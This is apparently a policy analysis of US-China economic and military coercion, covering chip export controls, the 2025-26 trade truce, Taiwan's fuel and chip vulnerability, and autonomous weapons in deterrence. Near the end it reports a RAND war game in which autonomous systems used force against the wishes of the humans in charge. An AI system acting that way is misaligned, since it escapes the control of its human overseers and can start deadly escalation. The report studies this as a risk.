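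According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule could also affect H200s that Chinese companies had to keep abroad under Beijing's import policy.

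The curb took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing had vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but China's statement on the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

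China passed up a chance to retaliate within days. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill. China kept its separate ban on exporting goods with military uses to American military buyers.

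The extension also means the ban could return soon, because it lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) cites analysts who note that the suspension now ends at roughly the same time as the truce. It ends 17 days after the truce expires, so Beijing can see whether Washington renews the truce before deciding whether to bring back the ban.

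Trump and Xi may settle the matter sooner. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). AsiaOne reports that another extension of the truce is likely to wait for the Miami summit. Sources told Patrick in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). Analysts expect little from the meeting beyond stability.

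### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Washington's willingness to bargain over chips depends partly on how well it thinks the controls work. Supporters can point out that Chinese customers spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on chips from an older Nvidia generation, and that Chinese companies rented chips abroad. They would hardly have done either if Chinese chips were as good and plentiful. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main problem was restrictions on chips, not a lack of money.

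Critics think the controls have mainly helped China's chipmakers. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken much of the Chinese market. Huang similarly said in April 2026 that giving up that market would be a disservice to the United States. Chinese AI is also good enough to attract foreign users, and the Trump administration is considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

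Both sides can be partly right, since the controls could slow Chinese laboratories while helping Chinese chipmakers. China's progress does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how fast its laboratories would have advanced with unlimited American chips.

The controls could delay progress without stopping it. Suppose, again for illustration, that they reduce a laboratory's compute from 100 to 60 and that better software doubles what each chip can do every year. The laboratory then reaches any given level of effective compute about nine months later. If rented and smuggled chips bring its compute back up to 80, the delay falls to about four months. This shows why Washington wants to close the gaps in the controls, and why a Chinese model that appears a few months after an American one is consistent with either view.

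A nine-month delay matters little if AI improves gradually and everyone eventually gets similar systems, but it could matter a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development. Officials who expect that speedup would be reluctant to trade chip controls for minerals or soybeans, however much China offered.

Chip controls are difficult to use in coercive bargaining. If they work well, Washington has a strong reason to keep them whatever China does, so China gains little by making concessions. If they work badly, lifting them is not much of a reward. They are most useful for bargaining when China still wants the chips but Washington can tolerate selling them, as seemed to be the case with the H200 for part of 2026.

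### What is holding the truce together?

The truce clearly passes the first test for an equilibrium, which is that each side withholds some harm it could do. Both still do a good deal of harm, but China could also bring back its October 2025 controls and its gallium ban. The United States could revive its ownership rule and raise tariffs, though the Supreme Court has made it harder to raise them suddenly.

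The second test is whether the two governments hold back because they expect harm in return. The events of October 2025 are the best evidence that they do. Washington adopted the ownership rule, China answered with its mineral controls, and Washington then suspended the rule in exchange for a pause in those controls. The dispute over chip-design software earlier that year was similar. In both cases, one government withdrew a specific measure soon after its rival had made it harmful to keep.

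Market pressure may also have mattered. American share prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, when Trump threatened the extra tariff, and he softened his tone within two days. But investors sold partly because they expected a trade war to damage American companies, so China's threat may have influenced the president partly through the market. Fear of falling share prices also doesn't easily explain why Washington suspended the ownership rule in particular.

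Domestic politics explains the terms of the deal better than it explains why there was a deal. Soybean purchases please American farmers, and Trump faced midterm elections. If the midterms were the main reason for American restraint, policy should have become harsher after the Republicans lost them in November 2026. The new chip rule did come within two weeks of the loss, but so did Huang's resignation, and it's impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the election or the resignation led to the rule. China had its own reasons for calm, including a weak economy and supply problems caused by the war in Iran. That war also gave Washington a reason to avoid a second crisis.

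Trump favours a personal explanation. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Regular meetings give both leaders a reason not to spoil the next one, and the extensions have tended to come at or just before them. The leaders' relationship may help them reach deals, but it did not stop tariffs from passing 100% in April 2025, when both were in power. Nobody will know how much the truce depends on that relationship until one of them leaves office. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

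Both sides may also be trying to gain time. Ryan Hass, a former adviser to President Obama on China, told *The New York Times* that Beijing wants to prolong this "fragile stability" for as long as it can. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned to keep its promises step by step. A government that doubts Washington's assurances has reason to do this, because it can withhold the remaining steps if the United States becomes tougher. It also lets China deliver less than Washington expected without committing a single clear breach that Washington could punish.

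Buying time is compatible with deterrence, since a government may need time because it fears what its rival could do today. But buying time makes the third test, that neither side would gain by departing on its own, much harder to pass for long. In the earlier example, suppose that breaking the truce would be worth 60 to either side before retaliation. At first neither breaks it, because retaliation would do 80 or 100 of damage. The threat that starts at 100 loses 20% of its force each year and falls below 60 after about 2.3 years. The one that starts at 80 loses 10% each year and falls below 60 after about 2.7 years. The truce then fails, although neither government has changed its aims or made a mistake.

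The truce has done better on the fourth test, surviving shocks, than its short extensions might suggest. In its first 13 months it survived a Supreme Court ruling, a war in the Middle East, an American election, a spy scandal and new chip controls. Most of these did not directly damage China's interests, but the November chip controls did. Their full effects won't appear until February, when existing data centres will need licences.

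The truce may make smaller restrictions easier to impose. If Washington is confident that China won't cut off minerals over a limited chip rule, it can adopt one at less risk. China can likewise slow its mineral licences without expecting tariffs of 100%. This resembles the stability-instability paradox between nuclear powers. Neither government knows exactly how far it can go before the other abandons the truce.

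The evidence so far supports a narrow form of mutual deterrence. Each government seems to have drawn back from its most damaging economic measures partly because it feared the other's, but they have not settled their dispute over AI chips, and each is trying to become less vulnerable to the other's threats. The next few months could help distinguish deterrence from the other explanations. If China let its mineral ban return in late January and Washington then softened its rule on rented chips, that would be good evidence that the threat of retaliation still works. A quiet renewal of the truce would be weaker evidence, because almost every explanation predicts it.

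## Can energy and chip factories be held hostage?

A ban on gallium exports does not damage the mine, and the government that imposed it can lift it quickly. A rival can also blockade, seize or bomb the places where a country stores fuel, makes chips or runs AI. That harm can arrive within days or minutes, is visible to everyone, and often falls on a third country. Wrecking a factory also destroys something the attacker might have wanted, which gives both sides a reason for restraint but makes the threat harder to believe.

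### Taiwan's fuel and chips

Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips but produces only 4.2% of the energy it uses, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker, uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity and may use 15% by about 2030.

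| Source of electricity | Share in 2025 | Fuel in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | About 12 days |
| Coal | 35% | About 40 days |
| Renewables | 13% | None needed |
| Nuclear | 1% | Last reactor closed in May 2025 |

Gas is the weak point in Taiwan's electricity supply because it is hard to store. If imports stopped and Taiwan kept using electricity at the normal rate, it would lose about half its supply within two weeks and most of the rest after 40 days. Renewables would then provide 13% of normal output, barely more than TSMC alone uses. Rationing would make the stocks last longer, and a Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could hold out for more than 40 days.

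The 2026 war in Iran tested part of this system. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) describes how Taiwan replaced that supply with cargoes from elsewhere, some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Both countries reportedly cooperated, partly because they wanted chip production to continue. Taiwan's state gas company expected to pay about $6.5 billion extra for oil and gas by midsummer, but in May the government said there had been no shortages of electricity or oil (Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026)). Chipmakers also lost much of their helium, 86% of which had come from Qatar. TSMC coped partly because it had learned to recycle helium during earlier shortages.

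Taiwan's success in 2026 is weak evidence of how it would fare under a Chinese quarantine, because the replacement tankers could sail into port freely. Beijing took the chance to suggest that unification would solve Taiwan's energy shortages. The offer was also close to a threat, because Beijing could itself stop the tankers. Taiwan's deputy economy minister called the proposal "impossible", according to AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026).

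### Who would have to fire first?

In a CSIS scenario, China begins by announcing customs rules that require every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan to file a declaration with Chinese authorities. It avoids the word "quarantine" and concentrates on one main port. If most companies comply, China could scale back the operation after about a week, according to Taiwan News, having shown that it can set conditions for ships to reach Taiwan. In a harsher version, the rules cover the whole island, and China stations more than ten vessels around the port of Kaohsiung alone.

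A quarantine is more likely in the near term than a full blockade or an invasion, according to CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*. A blockade could frighten shipowners away from nearby Chinese ports as well as Taiwan's, whereas a quarantine would probably do little damage to China's own trade (The Maritime Executive's *China’s Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade*). A Hoover Institution chapter notes that Beijing could also present inspections as ordinary policing of its own territory.

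China may already be rehearsing a blockade of Taiwan. Its coast guard began regular patrols east of the island in June 2026 and had publicised at least seven by the end of November, according to gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026). Taiwanese officials see the patrols as rehearsals, while Beijing calls them routine law enforcement. On one patrol, a Chinese ship announced by radio that it was enforcing the law, and Taiwan's coast guard replied that China had "absolutely no jurisdiction" there (gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026)).

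Under customs rules, shipping companies would first have to choose whether to comply. Complying would help establish China's authority over the route, but a company that refused might lose access to Chinese ports, which for most large lines are worth far more than Taiwan's. If a company refused and its ship sailed on, China would have to board it or let it pass. Taiwan could then escort ships, as its navy and coast guard practised doing together for the first time in August (MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026)), and a Chinese captain would have to decide whether to stop a warship. Each side can therefore keep leaving the other to decide whether to shoot, but each such move brings armed ships closer together.

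Analysts disagree about whether China could coerce Taiwan this way without violence. The Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* argues that it could. Quiggin (2026), in *China’s last best hope for conquering Taiwan has already failed*, replies that calling a blockade a quarantine works only if both sides accept it, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba because it didn't want a war either. Quiggin is right that Taiwan could refuse to accept it, but shipowners and their insurers might comply anyway. Tang, in *The Insurance Trigger*, points out that when insurers stopped covering war risks in the Persian Gulf in 2026, tanker transits dropped from 138 to fewer than eight within days. But Iran was attacking its neighbours with missiles and drones at the time, and a customs announcement might frighten insurers much less.

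A long quarantine is more dangerous than a short one, even if each encounter is fairly safe. If there is one confrontation a day and each has a 1% chance of leading to shooting, the chance of at least one shooting is about 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. Taiwan's small gas reserve would give China's demand a deadline, which threats meant to force an opponent to act often lack, but it would also force Washington to decide quickly whether to send its own escorts.

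Even if Taiwan were willing to accept customs declarations, it would have little assurance that China would stop there. China's stated aim is unification, so Taiwan would expect the next demand to be larger. It would therefore have a reason to resist early, while the ships involved are still coast guard cutters rather than warships.

### What the war games found

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham report on 26 war games that CSIS ran to study a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. China's moves ranged from boarding merchant ships with coast guard crews to attacking Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces. Taiwan could submit or fight, and the amount of outside help varied. In most of the games, the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, but in five "free-play" games the players decided.

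At the higher levels of escalation the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Chinese losses were often greater, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). Players on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. Taiwan News reports that both sides suffered casualties in every scenario, with or without foreign intervention.

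CSIS concludes that a blockade would not be a low-risk option for Beijing. The games support this, but they can't show how likely a war would be. The designers chose how many games to run at each level of violence, so the number of violent games reflects those choices. Only the free-play games bear directly on whether people would escalate, and there were just five of them. Players also can't feel what a president would feel after losing a real fleet.

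China did worse in war games where it invaded. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports 24 runs of an amphibious assault. The defenders usually kept Taiwan autonomous, but American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of people, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Together, the two sets of games suggest why a quarantine might tempt Beijing and why it might not stay limited.

### Does the "silicon shield" work?

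Many Taiwanese politicians and some foreign analysts believe that the chip factories protect the island. The journalist Craig Addison popularised this idea as the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. China's industry needs Taiwanese chips, and other countries that rely on them have a reason to defend Taiwan. Sceptics answer that the factories make Taiwan a more valuable prize. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state-backed think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

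Both claims can be true, so the question is which effect is larger. Let *L* be China's loss if Taiwanese chip production stops, and *R* the extra harm it would suffer because the factories make other countries respond more strongly. Let *F* be the value to China of working factories, *p* its chance of taking the island and *s* the chance that the factories would still work afterwards. Finally, let *D* be what China gains by depriving the United States of chips. The factories discourage an attack on balance if

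*L* + *R* > *psF* + *D*.

The factories would probably not work after an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its chipmaking machines remotely. If *s* is 10%, *p* is 50% and *F* is 20, the prospect of capturing the factories adds only 1 to the value of attacking.

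Depriving the United States of chips is a more serious motive, because China wouldn't need to capture anything. The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | *L* | *R* | *psF* | *D* | Effect of the factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and its rivals both depend on Taiwan | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 | Discourage attack |
| China needs the chips less, and rivals are less willing to fight | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | Encourage attack |
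| The United States also makes more chips at home | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Discourage attack |

American export controls weaken Taiwan's silicon shield by reducing what China would lose if chip production on the island stopped. TSMC's new factories in Arizona may make Washington less willing to fight for Taiwan, but they also reduce the damage China could do to American AI by stopping that production. Taiwan could be in the worst position during the years when the American commitment to defend it is fading faster than American dependence on its chips.

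China would have to weigh more than chips before blockading Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce China's output by about 9% in the first year and America's by about 3%. China would therefore severely damage its own economy to hurt its rival, which would make little sense unless its leaders believed that the two countries were close to a decisive moment in AI.

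Taiwan's "silicon shield" gives it less protection against a quarantine. China could inspect incoming shipments while letting finished chips leave, so neither its own industry nor anyone else's would suffer at first. But to put real pressure on Taiwan, it would have to hold up fuel, and the chip factories would then lose power. China may therefore be unable to extract much from Taiwan without disrupting the world's chip supply.

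### Could rivals cut off each other's electricity?

The United States and China are much harder to deprive of electricity than Taiwan is. The International Energy Agency's estimates for data centres, in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours), show how much electricity AI and other computing need.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity generated in 2024 | About 4,400 | About 10,000 |
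| Used by data centres in 2024 | About 180 | About 100 |
| Expected increase in data-centre use by 2030 | About 240 | About 175 |

China's electricity use grew by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is more than American data centres are expected to use in 2030. China can therefore power new data centres more easily, but it lacks the best chips to put in them. American companies can buy those chips but often have to wait for power.

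Neither China nor the United States could shut down the other's existing data centres with an embargo. China generates more than half its electricity from coal, most of which it mines itself, and the United States has its own gas. An American naval blockade would hurt Chinese transport and chemical plants, which need imported oil, long before it cut power to data centres.

Withholding equipment would work more slowly. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more. But the main suppliers include South Korea and Mexico, so China has no chokepoint there. China does make most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, which can help a data centre start up before its grid connection is ready. Three firms based in the United States, Germany and Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines, but China could manage without them because it has many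 other ways to generate power. Beijing therefore has somewhat more to withhold, but a ban would mostly delay new American sites without affecting those already running.

A cyberattack could cut power much faster. In February 2024 American security agencies and several allies said that Chinese state hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport companies. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, the grid is already a hostage in Schelling's sense, because the hackers could harm it but are holding back. But a power cut is hard to limit to AI. It would also hit hospitals and homes, and the victim might see it as the start of a war.

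### Computing within range of Iran

AI companies have also looked abroad for electricity, particularly to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced American technology, including Nvidia chips. It planned a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. At full power all year, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of what all American data centres used in 2024.

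In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said drones directly struck two in the UAE and another landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). About 60 cloud services went down or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and customers lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps.

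Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were believed to be the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody has established whether the strikes affected American military computing. Data centres are easy to disable because their cooling units and generators stand in the open. The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026).

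Iran's armed forces then made a more explicit threat in April, releasing a video that named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a potential target and mapped a location that had not been public. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE will probably spread most of the data centres around the country, and officials are considering air defences and underground halls. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

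Iran's threat seems to have changed how the UAE builds data centres without making it give up the project or its American partners. Spreading data centres out will also make the next threat weaker. These strikes came during an open war, so although they are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, they do little to show that a great power would bomb a rival's in peacetime.

Closing the Strait of Hormuz did far more damage than the attacks on computing. In the first half of 2025, almost 21 million barrels of oil and petroleum products passed through it each day (Ferragamo, *The Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Traffic fell from more than 130 ships a day before the war to an average of 12 in the first half of August, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Dwindles As US Threatens Economic Pressure* (2026). The same article reports that Washington said it could keep up its own blockade of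 Iran indefinitely. A ceasefire reached in June had already collapsed.

By early December, Iran had held the Strait of Hormuz for nine months and neither side had given in, which shows that controlling a vital chokepoint does not guarantee that a state gets what it wants. In *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), the Iranian state outlet Press TV presents the United States as having to continue the war or accept seven Iranian conditions, and asks whether Washington could be trusted to keep another agreement. Hilotin, in *Did Iran overplay its Hormuz leverage?*, argues that Iran weakened its position by attacking merchant ships during the ceasefire.

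The American military spent months trying to protect tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, but by September the result was still a stalemate (Oman Observer's *Attacks keep the Strait of Hormuz in a lethal stalemate* (2026)). Escorting ships to Taiwan would work better only if China were less willing than Iran to fire on them.

### Berlin, Cuba and the oil embargo

Great powers have cut off each other's supplies before, with very different results.

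| | Berlin, 1948–49 | Cuba, 1962 | Japan, 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies cut off | Food, coal and other goods arriving by land and water | Missiles and other offensive weapons | Most imported oil |
| Way round it | An airlift | None, but food and fuel still arrived | Conquest of oilfields in the Dutch East Indies |
| Main demand | Drop plans for a West German state | Remove the missiles | Leave China and Indochina |
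| Result | Soviet Union lifted the blockade after 11 months | Soviet Union removed the missiles | War after about four months |

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. The Western powers flew in supplies, eventually about 2.3 million tons, rather than send an armed convoy. The Soviet Union would have had to shoot down unarmed aircraft to stop them, and it chose not to. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of West Germany.

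An airlift could not keep Taiwan supplied. The island imports as much gas by weight in about five weeks as the Berlin airlift delivered in total cargo over 15 months. The nearest equivalent is an escorted convoy, which would leave China to choose between shooting and letting the supplies through, as the airlift left the Soviet Union to choose in Berlin.

The Cuban quarantine withheld much less. It stopped weapons but not food or oil, so neither Cuba nor the Soviet Union was running out of anything it needed to survive. It also could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. President Kennedy secured their removal by threatening further action, promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

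The oil embargo on Japan started as an attempt to restrain the country. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop all oil sales, but officials refused to release the money to pay for them, and Britain and the Dutch joined in. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. Japan had enough oil in storage for two years at most, and its navy would use it faster in a war.

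Every month of waiting therefore made Japan weaker, while the United States was building a much larger fleet. Powell's model of preventive war shows why a state in that position could attack even if it expected to lose. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of winning now and expects a 10% chance next year, and war would destroy 20% of benefits worth 10. Attacking is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 10, or about 1.7. If war would destroy 60%, attacking would be worth 1.2 and waiting up to 1.4, so the state would wait.

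Japan also had a military way out that the targets in 1948 and 1962 lacked or didn't need. It could seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and it attacked Pearl Harbor largely to keep the American fleet from interfering. Complying would have meant giving up the war it had fought in China since 1937. That was a far greater sacrifice for Japan's leaders than reopening some roads was for Stalin, and they had little reason to think that American demands would end there.

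China has less reason to attack over chip controls than Japan had over the 1941 oil embargo, though its position resembles Japan's in that the factories it needs are just across the Taiwan Strait. Japan restored most of the oil output of the Dutch East Indies after conquering them, while a captured chip factory would probably stop working. China can also make weaker chips itself and keep using the ones it has, so its data centres would not have to shut down by a certain date. And both sides now have nuclear weapons, which make war look much worse than waiting. A chip embargo would come closer to the 1941 case if Chinese leaders believed that a short delay in AI would leave their country permanently at America's mercy.

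A blockade of Taiwan's fuel would leave much less time to respond than the 1941 oil embargo left Japan. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after that embargo, but Taiwan's natural gas would run out in 12 days.

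## Do autonomous weapons help keep threats limited?

If a Taiwanese escort ship had no crew, sinking it would kill nobody. A Chinese captain might then be more willing to fire on it, and Taiwan might have less reason to fire back. Uncrewed weapons could therefore make clashes more common but each clash less dangerous.

Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Like those drones, autonomous weapons keep crews out of danger. But a leader could also use them to commit to carrying out a threat, and they could escalate a fight before anyone decides to.

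### Cheap threats that can last

Theorists have usually held that a threat is more believable if it involves a sacrifice that a bluffing state would not make. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in West Germany, where a Soviet invasion would have killed Americans and drawn their country into the war. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, argues that such signals show that a state is willing to start a fight, but not that it is willing to continue one. A Reaper drone then cost about $12 million, a tenth as much as an F-22 fighter, and its pilot could sit in Nevada. A state with drones can therefore threaten to keep striking for years without losing anyone.

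Suppose a state loses 2 units for each month of strikes with crewed aircraft and 0.2 units with drones, and the target can hold out for eight months.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one month | 2 | 0.2 |
| Would a state that values winning at 1 bluff for a month? | No | Yes |
| Cost of eight months | 16 | 1.6 |
| Would a state that values winning at 10 last eight months? | No | Yes |

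The target learns little about the attacker's resolve from the first drone strikes, because a state that cares little about the dispute could launch them too. But with drones, a determined state can credibly threaten to outlast its target.

Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, her results challenge the belief that costly signals are the most credible. The survey measured officers' opinions about threats, and their governments might respond differently to a real one. Zegart also limits her argument to advanced drones used against a state that has none. The United States and China can each shoot drones down and send their own, so neither could punish the other as easily.

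Drones also make it harder to promise restraint, and a group that expects strikes whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. The political scientists Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto studied drone strikes on terrorist groups and concluded that the strikes do great damage but convey threats and assurances poorly, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021).

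### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used war games to test whether having a crew on board could explain such a difference.

He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three read that it was a plane whose four crew members had died.

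| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended strikes | Teams that would send a recovery mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 | 1, "if easy" |
| Crewed plane | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed group. The teams' discussions also differed. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while a player on one drone team joked about sending the enemy a bill.

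Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario and a choice of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

These players were military planners advising a commander. A president might care more about public opinion and be more cautious. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon sent a large naval force but never ordered a strike. The drone teams also wanted to respond to the attack. One of them threatened force if it happened again, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a state's patience. His theory also covers only the state that loses the machine. A drone that kills sailors gives their government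 as much reason to retaliate as a crewed bomber would.

Lower risks can also tempt governments into more confrontations. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force. In 2016, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked experts and members of the public when they would deploy or shoot down drones and crewed aircraft. Almost 70% were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. In another of his war games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. He expects drones to bring more frequent but generally milder conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. This resembles the stability-instability paradox, except that the confidence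 comes from drones rather than nuclear weapons.

Whether drones make war less likely depends on whether they lower the risk from each incident enough to offset any increase in the number of incidents. Suppose two rivals have five armed incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of leading to war. Their yearly risk is about 10%. If drones raised the number of incidents to 20 but cut the chance of war from each to 0.3%, the yearly risk would fall to about 6%. If they cut that chance only to 1%, the yearly risk would rise to about 18%. None of these studies measures both the number of incidents and the chance of war from each for great powers.

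### Letting a machine carry out the threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a leader could make a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed rival more believable by giving control of the launch to a computer, which takes the consequences into account only if someone programs it to.

Suppose a challenger would gain 1 from an unanswered attack and lose 10 if the defender retaliated. If the challenger thinks a human leader would retaliate 5% of the time, attacking is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If it thinks a machine would retaliate 90% of the time, attacking is worth 0.1 − 9 = −8.9. But a machine with a 0.5% chance each year of mistaking something else for an attack would have an 18% chance of making that mistake at least once in 40 years.

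To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments on British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to help Estonia in certain ways. Each participant saw one randomly assigned threat: a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out.

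Participants found the explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. Automation strengthened these effects in all three samples, but not consistently on every measure. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, so Russia might have gained the concession it wanted but faced a better-armed opponent afterwards. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

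The participants only had to imagine the machine, but a real coercer would have to convince its rival that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Dead Hand, that checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a working link to the leadership. If it found explosions and no link, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Because Moscow kept the system secret, Dead Hand could help ensure retaliation but could not add to Soviet bargaining power during a crisis.

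Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about military AI and expects the technology to have no uniform effect on deterrence. Autonomy and speed can make punishment more certain, but they can also weaken assurance, because a rival that complies can't count on anyone to stop the machine. An algorithm is harder to display than a missile, and a state that reveals how its system works may help its enemy defeat it. Lonergan thinks states may be able to deter particular uses of military AI in particular crises but doubts they can deter its development.

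### Escalation that nobody chose

In 2010 automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a similar spiral between two armed forces, which strategists call a flash war, might kill thousands before anyone could intervene.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe an early war game in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced China and North Korea. Players could put their forces on different autonomous settings, and some did so to show resolve. At one point, autonomous systems used force in a situation nobody had foreseen, against the wishes of the humans in charge. Wong and her colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. That agrees with Lin-Greenberg's results, since a rival has less to fear from sinking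 a ship with no crew.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes games that CSIS ran in early 2023 to test a different danger, that not knowing how much a rival relies on AI might lead to escalation. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience and played one of two nuclear-armed rivals in a dispute over a third country. Some, chosen at random, received an estimate of the other side's AI capabilities, while the rest were told that these were unknown. In the first round each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ statistically significantly. More than 60% of each group mixed diplomatic, economic, military and information measures.

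CSIS takes this as evidence that AI does not inherently cause escalation. But with 29 players in two groups, the games could reliably detect only a very large difference. The players also made every decision themselves, at human speed, against a rival whose moves the designers had fixed. The games therefore tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI, while the RAND game tested what happens when machines act first. CSIS expects the danger to grow once fighting starts, because attacking an enemy's sensors and command networks might blind the enemy and trigger an automated response.

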